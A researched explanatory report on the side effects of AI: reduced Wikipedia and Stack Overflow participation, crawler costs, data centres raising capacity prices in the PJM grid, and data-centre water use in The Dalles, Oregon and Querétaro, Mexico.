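Someone who gets an answer from a chatbot doesn't see Wikipedia's edit button or its appeal for donations. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports Wikimedia's warning that fewer visits may lead to fewer volunteers and donors. Errors in articles would then go uncorrected for longer, and future models would train on worse text.

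Some evidence suggests that editors contribute less when their audience shrinks. The economists Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu studied China's 2005 block of Wikipedia and found that editors of the Chinese edition who lived elsewhere, and could still edit, contributed about 43% less on average after it. But the block removed most of the audience at once, along with many fellow editors, so it is weak evidence of what an 8% fall would do.

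The evidence from the AI period is weaker. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Lyu and colleagues (2025), which found that Wikipedia articles similar to ChatGPT's output lost more readers after ChatGPT's release, but found less evidence of a drop in editing. This is plausible, because people who only want to look up a single fact probably wouldn't have become editors anyway.

If editing eventually fell by the same 8% as page views, Wikipedia would lose about 720,000 hours of editing a year. Replacing that work would cost $2.8 million to $22 million at the two wages above. The loss to readers could be much larger than the wages, since millions of people may read one corrected article. It could also be close to zero if the people who stop visiting would never have edited.

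Lost donations need separate treatment because their cost is whatever useful work the foundation can no longer afford. The missing gift is not itself a resource cost, since the donor still has the money.

### The collapse of Stack Overflow

The programmers' forum Stack Overflow shows how far such a decline can go. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts of new questions from the site's public database:

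| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions, and older months have had more time for deletions, so the real fall is probably steeper.

Nearly half of the fall from the peak came before ChatGPT. One explanation is the site's strict moderation. According to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), moderators and users closed or downvoted almost half of newcomers' questions after 2014. But if questions had kept falling in a straight line at the earlier rate, there would still have been about 66,000 in September 2026, so something else must explain most of the difference.

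*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) is the main study of the first six months. It compares Stack Overflow with the Russian and Chinese forums, and also with two mathematics forums, chosen because early ChatGPT was bad at mathematics. The 25% fall in posts was the effect at the end of the six months, and the average effect over the period was 15%. Both figures include questions and answers. For questions alone, the average fall was about 10%, and the statistical evidence for it was weak.

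In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) predicted Stack Overflow's daily visitors from the traffic of other popular websites and found about a million fewer than expected, a 12% shortfall. They also found markedly fewer questions on 50 topics than in the same months a year earlier. Programming communities on Reddit showed no decline, which the researchers attributed to stronger social ties there.

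In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) argue that both designs can mistake other changes for an effect of ChatGPT. A comparison with other websites can pick up anything that happened only to Stack Overflow, and a comparison with the previous year can pick up a long decline. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 Reddit advice communities with 90 hobby communities, where people mostly post projects and photographs. Advice posts did not fall in the six months after ChatGPT's release, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. They then repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 66 earlier dates, and often found "effects" as large as the published ones because different communities were already growing or shrinking at different rates.

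This is a good reason to distrust the exact early percentages, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI emptied Stack Overflow, since ordinary drift between communities doesn't produce a 99% fall in under four years. Reddit's survival suggests that people still want company and personal experience from strangers, even if they no longer need strangers' help with code.

The loss matters because it seems to include advanced questions as well as simple, repetitive ones. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, found that advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8% of those about the programming language Python, while basic ones nearly vanished. But the total number of questions was shrinking. If these shares hold for the whole site, advanced questions fell by 86%, from about 16,000 in November 2022 to 2,200 in December 2025. Expert contributors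 are also leaving. In a study of 24,304 contributors described in The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026), those with the highest reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate.

Stack Overflow's head of community replied that such reports confuse "a change in how people access knowledge" with its disappearance, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). That is partly right, because the old answers are still online and programmers now get help faster. But when an assistant solves a new problem, the solution stays in a private conversation. The assistant's developer may be able to train on it, but other programmers and rival developers can't see it. Shared knowledge can therefore shrink even while leading companies have plenty of data.

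### Charging crawlers and blocking them

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy its articles, so Wikimedia can't charge for the text, but it can charge for delivery. Its paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, offers companies fast and reliable access, and the foundation is charging firms such as Google and Meta while slowing down some scrapers, according to ChinaTechNews' *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026). The service brought in about $3.4 million in the year to June 2024, slightly more than the whole hosting bill. The amount each customer pays is not public. The money goes to the foundation, and editors remain unpaid.

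In the comments under the article by Mueller and colleagues, the Wikipedia editor HaeB pointed out that Wikimedia offered no bulk download of the Commons files and apparently no paid access to them either. Wikimedia's rules limited bots to 25 megabits a second for media files. At that speed, copying Commons would take almost six years if the average file is 4 megabytes. Mueller replied that crawlers also scrape text that Wikimedia already offers in bulk, probably because their operators prefer one tool that works on every website. Better downloads would therefore help but not stop the scraping.

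Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began testing another approach in July 2025. Under "pay per crawl", a site sets a price for each request, and a crawler must agree to pay before it gets the page. An economist who follows Pigou would like this, especially if rarely visited pages cost more. But it works only if the site can recognise the crawler, and the bots in Wikimedia's 2025 figures were disguised as human visitors. Wikimedia has asked AI companies to make their systems easy for website owners to identify.

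Blocking has the same problem and can also hurt legitimate visitors. Some sites use Anubis, a program that makes each visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before a page opens. This delays people with old phones and shuts out those who have turned off JavaScript, while a developer with a large data centre has enough computing power to solve the puzzles.

Blocking AI crawlers also harms archives. Sites usually turn crawlers away by listing the unwanted ones in a text file called robots.txt. Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, warn that such measures are too crude to separate AI companies from researchers and libraries, and that a more closed web would favour the few companies able to buy data. In August 2025 Reddit blocked the Internet Archive, which preserves copies of web pages for the public, from saving most of its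 site. Reddit said AI companies had been scraping its posts from the archive's copies.

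## Household electricity bills and data centres in the PJM grid

A data centre can raise a household's electricity bill even if it pays its own bill in full, because everyone on a grid pays prices that depend on total demand. The best-documented case is PJM Interconnection, which runs the high-voltage grid and the wholesale power markets in all or parts of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. According to Power Magazine, it serves 67 million people. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world.

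### How the auction sets one price for all capacity

PJM's customers pay for electricity and also for capacity, a promise from power plants to be available when demand peaks. PJM buys capacity in an auction, normally about three years ahead:

1. PJM forecasts peak demand for the future year, including data centres that utilities expect to connect, and adds a reserve, currently 20%.
2. Owners of power plants offer capacity at a price per megawatt per day. Some customers offer to cut their use instead.
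3. PJM accepts offers from the cheapest upwards until it has roughly what it needs.
4. Every accepted seller gets the same price, that of the most expensive offer PJM accepted.

PJM then charges utilities and other suppliers, which pass the cost on to their customers. Each customer's share depends on how much power it used in the five summer hours of highest demand (Liu 2026, *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*).

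Paying every seller the same price gives owners a reason to offer at their true cost, since a low offer doesn't reduce what they receive. But it also means that a little extra demand can be very expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that PJM needs 100 units and can get them all at $50, for a total of $5,000. Data centres then add five units of demand, and the most expensive seller PJM needs to meet it asks for $150. All 105 units now cost $150 each, so existing buyers pay $15,000 instead of $5,000, and the data centres pay $750. No accepted seller asked for more than $150, so the five extra units cost at most $750 to provide. The extra $10,000 from existing buyers is a transfer to the owners of plants that were already there.

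High prices may still be useful if they lead investors to build, but so far they have brought few new plants. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) covers the auction announced in July 2026, in which PJM bought 138,318 megawatts of capacity for the year from June 2028. Only 525 megawatts came from new or enlarged plants. At the auction price of $325 per megawatt-day, that new capacity will earn about $62 million of the $16.4 billion total, or less than 0.4%. Some of the rest may keep old plants from closing, so it is not all a windfall.

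One reason for the weak response is that the auction guarantees a price for only one year, while a power plant takes decades to pay off. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), an inquiry for New Jersey's utility regulator, notes that PJM itself now considers this design incompatible with securing enough supply. In *The capacity market crisis is a design problem* (2026), Greene and Willey also blame overreliance on short-term prices. Builders also face equipment shortages, which PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* lists alongside data-centre growth as a cause of the shortfall.

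The July auction left PJM 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement, with a reserve of 14.7% instead of the 20% target. That target is meant to limit supply shortages to about one day in ten years. The higher risk of blackouts is a real economic loss, unlike most of the price increase, and it doesn't appear on anyone's bill.

### The market monitor's estimates

Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that watches PJM's markets for abuse, estimates the effect of data centres by rerunning the auction with the sellers' actual offers but without data-centre demand in the forecast. It attributes the difference between the real total and the rerun total to data centres.

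Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive in July 2026 that data centres accounted for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges over four auctions, or 46%. The $29.4 billion includes $6.3 billion from the latest auction.

| Year of supply (from June) | Price per megawatt-day | Total charges | Attributed to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | Not among the four auctions |
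| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

The $6.5 billion is what remains of the four-auction total after subtracting the other three estimates.

Since the 2026/27 auction, a price cap that PJM agreed with Pennsylvania's governor has limited how far extra demand can raise the price, so the falling estimates don't mean that data centres have become less important. According to Utility Dive, the monitor estimated that the 2027/28 auction would have cost $9.9 billion more without the cap.

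The rerun holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, so it gives a reasonable estimate of what data centres added to a given auction. It is less reliable for estimating what would have happened if they had never been built. Lower demand and prices would probably have led some old plants to close, which would have raised the price above the rerun's.

Other causes can look just as large when analysts remove them one at a time. PJM pays some plants to stay open past their planned closing dates, but it used to leave some of these plants out of the auction. In 2024 the Organization of PJM States, which represents state regulators, estimated that omitting two of them would add about $14.5 billion to the cost of the next auction, according to Utility Dive. PJM has since started counting such plants. When supply is this tight, a few thousand megawatts either way can change the price of all the capacity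 sold, so the estimates for separate causes may add up to more than the whole bill.

### What this adds to a household bill

The four-auction estimate averages $7.35 billion a year. If households pay 40% of capacity charges and average 2.5 members, that comes to about $110 a year per household, or $9 a month. Both assumptions are rough. The figure is also too high for customers whose utility owns its power plants or has long-term contracts because, according to PJM, the auction price does not apply to them.

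Bills have risen by more than this, because the monitor attributes only part of the capacity price to data centres and other charges have also gone up. Before the first expensive year began, Jaffe (2024), in *Consumer advocates from multiple states seek FERC relief from crushing capacity rates*, reported that some utilities' bills would rise by 10% to 20%. In Illinois, supply prices in 2026 are 29% to 50% higher than two years earlier, according to Sherman (2026) of the Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group. That range includes customers of Ameren, which is part of a neighbouring grid that had its own price spike. Capacity is roughly a fifth of the supply part of the bill.

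Data centres pay the same capacity price as households, but a price that households notice is unlikely to make an AI company build less. In an example Liu cites, a data centre drawing a steady 100 megawatts would pay $12.3 million a year at the highest price allowed in the next auction. A one-gigawatt site would therefore pay $123 million a year, compared with the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates it costs to build.

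### How much of the demand exists, and how much is AI

Much of the demand behind these prices did not exist at the time of the auctions. In the 2025/26 auction, forecast data-centre growth alone added about $7.7 billion, according to the monitor's figures in RTO Insider. Including data centres already in operation, the total was $9.3 billion, so more than 80% of the effect came from data centres that had not yet started up or reached full size.

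The monitor doesn't separate AI from other computing, such as email, video and company databases. Arman Shehabi and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that servers with AI chips used about 40 of the 176 terawatt-hours that American data centres consumed in 2023, or 23%. If AI had the same share of the price effect, it would account for about $7 billion of the $29.4 billion. If all the forecast growth were AI and the other auctions had the same split as the 2025/26 one, AI would account for about $26 billion. The actual amount is probably closer to the higher figure, because AI dominates new construction. The developers of frontier models are responsible for only part of it, since many other companies run AI too.

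### Who pays for transmission lines and substations

Households pay for transmission lines, substations and local wires through separate charges. A utility builds the equipment, and regulators let it recover the cost, plus a profit, from customers over several decades. For the largest lines, PJM spreads half the cost across the whole region according to peak demand and assigns the other half to the areas that use them most. Customers in a utility's area usually share the cost of its local projects.

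This can leave other people paying for equipment that serves a single customer. In *Will Electric Companies Protect Consumer Bills From Data Centers?* (2026), Jacobs, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes billions of dollars in planned transmission projects whose only purpose is to connect large data centres.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a utility's grid costs its customers $1 billion a year and everyone pays in proportion to peak demand. A data centre joins, makes up 5% of peak demand, and needs a new line.

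| | Grid cost per year | Data centre pays | Everyone else pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $1,000 million | – | $1,000 million |
| Line costing $60 million a year | $1,060 million | $53 million | $1,007 million |
| Line costing $36 million a year | $1,036 million | $52 million | $984 million |
| The $60 million line, but the data centre never opens | $1,060 million | Nothing | $1,060 million |

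With the more expensive line, the data centre pays less than the cost it creates, and others cover the remaining $7 million of the line's real cost. With the cheaper line, everyone else's total bill falls because the data centre also helps to pay for the existing grid. Others break even if the line costs about $53 million a year.

The last row shows the risk of a stranded asset, which is equipment that customers are still paying for even though the demand it was built for has gone or never came. Those customers may bear the loss, rather than the power company or the data centre that was expected to use the equipment.

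Forecasts of data-centre demand have already changed substantially. Exelon, which owns utilities in Chicago, Philadelphia, Baltimore and Washington, cut its list of "high probability" projects from 18 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 11 by July 2026, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026). This 7-gigawatt cut is about as large as PJM's capacity shortfall, although many of the removed projects may have been planned for later years. Developers often ask several utilities for power before choosing a site, and local opposition has stopped some projects.

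A mistaken forecast in the ordinary capacity auction costs customers one year's payments, most of which go to existing plants. But customers can end up paying for an unneeded power line or new power station for decades.

### Evidence that growth can lower rates

Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared electricity prices across American states from 2019 to 2024. Prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, and 10% more demand was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. This is probably because more customers were sharing the grid's fixed costs. The study doesn't fully rule out the reverse explanation, that cheap electricity attracted data centres and factories.

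Wiser and colleagues found that much of the increase in prices came from replacing old poles and wires, repairing storm damage, preventing wildfires, and buying expensive natural gas. These costs would have pushed up bills in many places even without data centres.

The study and the market monitor's estimates can both be right, because the study covers the years before PJM's first high capacity price took effect in June 2025. New demand tends to lower rates when the grid has spare power plants and needs few upgrades. It raises rates when capacity is scarce, as in PJM now, or when the new customer needs expensive equipment that others help pay for.

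PJM may also have made its prices higher than necessary. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reconstructed the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy and estimated that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, covers the AI industry and sells its own grid model, so it has an interest in the result. Even if the estimate is right, it does not rule out data centres as a cause of the higher prices, because less demand could also have lowered them.

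Consumer advocates have blamed power companies as well. According to Utility Dive, the advocates of three states asked in 2025 for a rerun of the 2025/26 auction and said a rerun could lead to more than $5 billion in refunds. They argued that existing plants had stayed out of the auction and that PJM had not done enough to limit sellers' market power.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On 4 March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies made the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, promising to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres' need for energy and infrastructure. Bowring says they can't keep this promise under PJM's current rules.

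In the auction example, everyone else's price rises from $50 to $150 even if the data centres pay their $750 in full. If they bring five new units of capacity with them, the price stays at $50. Bowring wants data centres to contract for their own generation. PJM would hold a separate auction for those that can't and sign 15-year contracts with the winners, which would give investors more certainty than a one-year price.

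Either approach works only if the capacity is new. If a data centre contracts with an existing nuclear plant, the plant leaves the auction that supplies everyone else, and the price rises anyway. The rule also would not undo the effect of data centres already connected, as the monitor acknowledged in an analysis that the American Public Power Association summarised.

### Federal orders and PJM's plan for power cuts

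The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power markets and must approve PJM's rules. In August 2026, PJM proposed that new customers of 50 megawatts or more either bring their own capacity or accept power cuts when the grid is under stress, starting in June 2027. PJM would no longer buy capacity for those that accepted cuts. Chilsen (2026), also of the Citizens Utility Board, welcomed this because PJM does not need to buy capacity for customers whose power it will cut in a shortage. The plan would have paid data centres for the cuts, though PJM suggested the pledge obliged them to refuse the money.

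In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large loads, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared to discriminate between customers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

The commission had earlier rejected a complaint in which the monitor asked it to bar PJM from connecting large customers it could not serve reliably. It called the complaint procedurally inadequate but agreed that it raised "very important issues", according to NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM LL Complaint* (2026). In June 2026, FERC ordered PJM and other grid operators to justify or change their rules for large customers within 60 days, according to the law firm White & Case. Advocates from five states objected that the order did not address who pays for grid upgrades, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center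 transmission costs*.

Large sites with their own generators could avoid transmission charges by reducing the demand on which the charges are based, with no upper limit. FERC has accepted a 50-megawatt threshold for this practice, partly because of the risk of shifting costs to others, according to the National Law Review.

PJM is also planning a special auction for the missing capacity. It had planned to open bidding on 30 September, but FERC approved only part of the plan and questioned how PJM would divide the cost (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). Maryland's consumer advocate had warned that the purchase could expose customers to as much as $562 million in long-term costs (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*). On 29 October, PJM filed a revised plan to open bidding on 1 March 2027 and announce the winners on 10 May (Marcellus Drilling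 News, 2026, *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart*).

The US Department of Energy has asked for better tracking of data-centre projects so that PJM can assign the cost of new generation to the customers responsible for it, even if they delay or cancel their projects (Howland 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

### Special tariffs for large customers

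States regulate retail rates, and some have approved special tariffs for large customers. AEP Ohio's tariff, in force since July 2025, requires new data centres above 25 megawatts to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. After the tariff took effect, requests for connections fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many of the earlier requests were speculative.

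Virginia regulators approved a similar tariff that will take effect for Dominion Energy in January 2027. Large customers must sign 14-year contracts and pay transmission and distribution charges on at least 85% of their contracted demand, and generation charges on at least 60%.

These tariffs protect well against stranded assets, though a contract of 12 or 14 years is much shorter than the life of a power line. Jacobs considers the protections adopted so far half-measures. The tariffs have little direct effect on the capacity price, but they can lower it indirectly if they remove speculative projects from PJM's forecast.

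### The dispute over the December auction

PJM plans to open its next auction on 9 December 2026 to buy capacity for the year starting in June 2029. FERC has approved a price range of $181.91 to $337.83 per megawatt-day. PJM's market monitor estimates that data centres will add $5 billion to $10 billion to the cost of the auction if it uses the current forecast.

PJM had intended to leave new data-centre demand out of this auction, but dropped the idea after FERC's October decision. On 27 November the consumer advocates of Ohio, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois asked FERC to postpone the auction, remove large data centres from the forecast and have PJM buy capacity for them separately. They argued that customers might never get their money back if the auction went ahead, because FERC rarely reruns auctions or orders refunds.

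PJM replied that every forecast is uncertain and that an emergency proceeding was the wrong place to make such a large change. Its board had already refused to seek a delay. Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026) reports that the board's chair, Paula Conboy, pointed to the price cap and warned that leaving data centres out could make the grid less reliable. The advocates answered that the cap limits the price of each megawatt but not how many megawatts PJM buys.

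Conboy's warning is a strong argument against simply removing data centres from the forecast. Those that get built will use power whether or not PJM planned for them, and if PJM can't cut them off, everyone shares the resulting shortage. The warning is a weaker argument against the advocates' full request, which includes a separate purchase for data centres, because there would still be about two and a half years to arrange that purchase before the power is needed.

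The board also said that assigning wholesale costs to data centres was generally a job for state regulators. But a state can only decide how to divide a capacity bill among its own customers. New Jersey can't stop data centres in Virginia from raising the auction price that New Jersey households pay.

FERC had not ruled on the delay by 4 December. It gave the parties until 17 December to respond to the complaint, which is two days after bidding is due to close.

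## Local water supplies in The Dalles and Querétaro

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and many data centres remove that heat by evaporating water. In 2025, Google's data centres used nearly 40% of the water in The Dalles, an Oregon city of about 16,000 people, according to OregonLive's *More Oregon water for Google's data centers, more concern over secrecy* (2026).

### How cooling uses water

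Evaporative cooling works like sweating. Pipes carry heat from the servers to a cooling tower, where some water evaporates and takes the heat with it. Evaporating a litre removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so cooling the servers can evaporate about 1.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour they use. The yearly average is lower because outside air provides much of the cooling in cool weather.

Salts stay behind when water evaporates, so operators regularly flush out the remaining water. This is why water withdrawal, all the water a site takes, is larger than water consumption, the part it doesn't return. In 2021 Google withdrew 355 million gallons in The Dalles (a US gallon is 3.8 litres). According to Google's profile of the site, it consumed almost 275 million of those gallons, or 77%.

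Dry cooling blows air over hot pipes and evaporates no water. But air carries heat away less effectively, so the fans work harder, and in hot weather the site may need refrigeration as well. A Google executive told The Free Press Journal that cooling with water uses about 10% less energy.

Power stations also evaporate water, mostly to cool their steam. According to the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026), American data centres consume 17 to 19 billion gallons a year directly. Generating their electricity consumed 211 billion gallons in 2023, or about 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. That figure probably includes evaporation from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams, much of which would happen anyway.

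At those rates, switching to dry cooling would save up to 1.5 litres of water on site per kilowatt-hour and add less than half a litre at power stations. But where the water is used matters more than the total, because a power station is often in another river basin, where its water use doesn't compete with the town's.

### Google's share of the city's water

In 2021, while The Dalles was negotiating a water deal for two more Google data centres, *The Oregonian* asked the city how much water the company already used. The district attorney ruled that the city had to answer, but the city sued the newspaper to avoid doing so, Data Center Dynamics reported. City attorneys called the figures a trade secret. Rogoway (2022) reports in *Google's Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show* that Google paid more than $100,000 towards the legal fight, which lasted 13 months. The council approved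 the water deal long before the city settled the case in December 2022.

The settlement released ten years of records and committed the city to honour future requests. *We Now Know How Much Water Google's Oregon Data Centers Use* (Moss, 2022) lists the records year by year. The later figures come from OregonLive and *As Google's water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (Ehrlich, 2026).

| Year | Google's use (million gallons) | Share of the city's water |
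|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 104 | 12% |
| 2017 | 124 | – |
| 2021 | 355 | 29% |
| 2024 | 434 | About a third |
| 2025 | Nearly 550 | Nearly 40% |

These shares imply that everyone else used about 870 million gallons in 2021 and no more than that in 2025, so Google seems to account for all of the recent growth in water use. Nobody has published how much of Google's water cools AI chips, and the site has served search and other products since about 2006.

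### Who paid for the new supply

Under the 2021 agreement, Google paid about $28.5 million for wells, tanks, pumps and pipes, and handed them to the city of The Dalles in October 2025. It also gave the city some of a former aluminium smelter's groundwater rights. In return, the city guaranteed Google a certain amount of water each year.

The day after the council authorised the agreement, Google signed a separate deal for tax breaks. The mayor, Richard Mays, called the two deals "closely related" at the time, according to Ehrlich's *The Dalles' mayor called OPB's data center story inaccurate* (2026). Google now gets a 92% discount on property taxes for its data centres. According to Fortune's *Is Google a bad neighbor?*, it still pays seven times as much tax as the county's next largest taxpayer.

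The new works include underground storage. In winter, when the streams have surplus water, the city treats some of it and pumps it into the aquifer, then pumps it back out in summer. The city stores about 100 million gallons a year this way, Columbia Gorge News reports. Google says the city will have 100 million extra gallons a year even after supplying the new data centres.

That claim is hard to reconcile with the records. The transferred rights cover just over 100 million gallons a year, according to a Google fact sheet (2026), so rights and storage together add a little over 200 million. Google's use rose by almost that much between 2021 and 2025, and another building is still to come. Part of the rise may have come from older buildings, which Google's claim doesn't cover.

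Oregon declared The Dalles a "critical groundwater area" in 1959 because water levels in its aquifer were falling fast. They recovered after the smelter closed. According to Google's profile, the company consumed 275 million gallons in 2021, just over half of the smelter's peak groundwater use. Google's 2025 withdrawals were therefore about as large as that peak, although most of the city's water now comes from streams.

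The city also plans to spend about $260 million on further water projects over 20 years. Google's payments, including its property taxes, should cover almost a quarter. Loans and higher rates will cover the rest, and the city forecasts that residential rates will rise 99% by 2036. A 7.3% increase took effect in February 2026, according to Columbia Community Connection. Some of the work replaces ageing equipment and would be needed even without Google. Google will also pay any increase in commercial rates.

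The most disputed project is a $70 million expansion of the city's reservoir, from 900 acre-feet to about 3,000 (an acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons). It requires 150 acres of national forest, which a bill in Congress would transfer to the city. The city and Google both deny that the expansion is for Google, and the city has had such a plan since 1991. But in 2020 city staff told federal regulators that the existing reservoir would be enough for at least ten years. *Data Centers Are Hogging This Town's Water* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the city expects residential demand to grow by 45% over 50 years and other demand by 200%. So businesses are probably the main reason for the project, whether or not Google is one of them.

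The Dog River fills the reservoir and supplies roughly 80% of the city's water. Between August and November, the city must leave only half a cubic foot per second in the river, which Ehrlich reports is generally too little for salmon and steelhead. City officials say that springs refill the river downstream and that the city takes no more than its water rights allow.

### Why a metered price can still be too low

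City officials have pointed out that Google pays for every gallon. *A Resolution Amending the City Fee Schedule* (City of The Dalles, 2025) sets the commercial price at $4.08 per thousand gallons after a small monthly allowance. This charge pays for pipes, pumps and treatment. The city pays nothing for the water itself, so the price doesn't rise when the river is low.

The missing part is the scarcity value, or what the next user would have gained from the same water. Kenneth Frederick and colleagues collected nearly 500 estimates of the value of water for *Economic Values of Freshwater in the United States* (1996). For irrigation, the median was $40 per acre-foot and the average was $75. Prices have since risen about 2.2-fold, making these roughly $88 and $165 today.

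Google's 550 million gallons are about 1,690 acre-feet. At the city's tariff they cost $2.24 million a year.

| Scarcity value used | Per acre-foot today | Added to Google's annual bill | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median for irrigation | $88 | $150,000 | 7% |
| Average for irrigation | $165 | $280,000 | 12% |
| Highest estimate for irrigation | $2,700 | $4.6 million | About 200% |

Leaving out scarcity makes little difference to the bill in an ordinary year, but where or when water is very short, the scarcity value can be twice the tariff. A charge that applied only from August to November would reflect this better than a higher price all year. The charge would make little financial difference to Google, but it might make dry cooling worthwhile on the driest days.

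The charges in the table cover all the water Google withdraws, including what it sends to the sewer. That is right for the Dog River, because the city's treated sewage goes into the Columbia and never returns to the Dog River. The irrigation values don't include harm to fish.

The tariff may also be too low to pay for growth. If the city borrowed $70 million for the reservoir expansion at 5% over 30 years, it would repay about $4.6 million a year. The expansion adds 2,100 acre-feet of storage, so if the city filled and emptied it once a year, the water would cost $6.65 per thousand gallons before treatment. Customers pay $4.08, so someone else would have to cover the difference.

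### Querétaro's data centres and the springs of Maconí

Querétaro, a state two hours' drive from Mexico City, had ten data centres and plans for 18 more when the Oxford researcher Ana Valdivia did fieldwork there in 2023. In *The supply chain capitalism of AI* (2024), she describes a protest that October by people from Maconí, an Indigenous mountain community about 150 kilometres from the state capital. They had walked for five days to demand water.

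In 2006 the government offered Maconí drinking water and better infrastructure in exchange for water from its springs. It then built a 123-kilometre aqueduct, which carries almost 50 million cubic metres a year to the capital and its industrial parks. The protesters said that the government had broken its promise and that the springs were drying up. One of them, Juan, said that people make a four-hour journey each day to fetch water, carrying 10 or 20 litres each.

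Data centres can't have caused most of this. The aqueduct deal came long before the current building boom, and the pipe also supplies a large city. Juan blamed a mine and two years without rain. A local group, Bajo Tierra Museo del Agua, found that industry's share of water consumption rose from 4% in 2003 to 40% in 2018, but the state's industries include car and aircraft factories.

Valdivia found it impossible to learn how much water the data centres used. Mexico's national water commission keeps a public register of concessions, which lists who may draw water and the most they may take each year, but not how much they actually take. A data centre that buys water from an industrial park or a public utility needs no concession of its own, so it need not appear in the register.

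Electricity figures give a rough upper limit on water use. Valdivia found a state document listing three planned Microsoft data centres with a combined demand of 49.5 megawatts. If they ran at full power all year and removed all their heat by evaporation, they would consume about 650,000 cubic metres of water, or 1.3% of what the aqueduct carries. If all 28 data centres were of the same average size, the figure would be 12%. Actual use should be well below this, unless the new sites are much larger. Even a few per cent matters in Querétaro, where the whole state was at risk of drought in 2022, according to Bajo Tierra.

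### Estimates of water per prompt

Public debate often focuses on how much water a chatbot uses to answer one question. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li et al., 2023) estimated that GPT-3 consumed half a litre of water for every 10 to 50 medium-length replies, depending on where and when it ran. *Measuring the Environmental Impact of Delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth et al., 2025), a paper from Google, estimated that the median text prompt to Gemini consumed 0.26 millilitres, or about five drops.

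| | GPT-3 reply, US average | Median Gemini prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, including cooling | 4.7 watt-hours | 0.24 watt-hours |
| Water for cooling on site | 2.2 ml | 0.26 ml |
| Water at power stations | 14.7 ml | Left out; about 0.75 ml at the same rate |
| Total | 16.9 ml | About 1 ml |

The published figures differ by a factor of 65. Including the water used at power stations in both reduces that to about 17, and nearly all of the remaining gap comes from differences in electricity use. Newer chips and software explain part of those differences, but Li and colleagues also had to assume GPT-3's electricity use, while Google measured its own. Such assumptions can come from weak sources. *From myth to metrics* traces one widespread claim, that a chatbot query uses ten times as much electricity as a Google search, to a remark by Alphabet's chairman about cost.

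Google's figure is also a median, so half of all prompts use more, and a long task by an AI agent can use far more. Neither column includes training. *Follow the Thing* (Valdivia, 2026) reports that Meta used 22 million litres of water to train Llama 3. Google withdraws about that much in The Dalles in four days.

A per-prompt water figure is almost useless to a town. If 77% of the water Google draws in The Dalles still evaporates, the site consumes as much each day as about 17 billion median Gemini prompts would, though most of that water presumably cools servers doing other work.

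### National totals and local shortages

Data centres use very little water compared with farming. American farms withdrew about 118 billion gallons a day for irrigation in 2015, according to the US Geological Survey, so a year of data centres' direct use equals about four hours of irrigation. The Water Foundation expects annual direct use to reach 60 to 110 billion gallons by 2030, which is still less than a day of irrigation. Data centres earn far more per gallon than most crops, so both sides could gain if data centres bought water from willing farmers.

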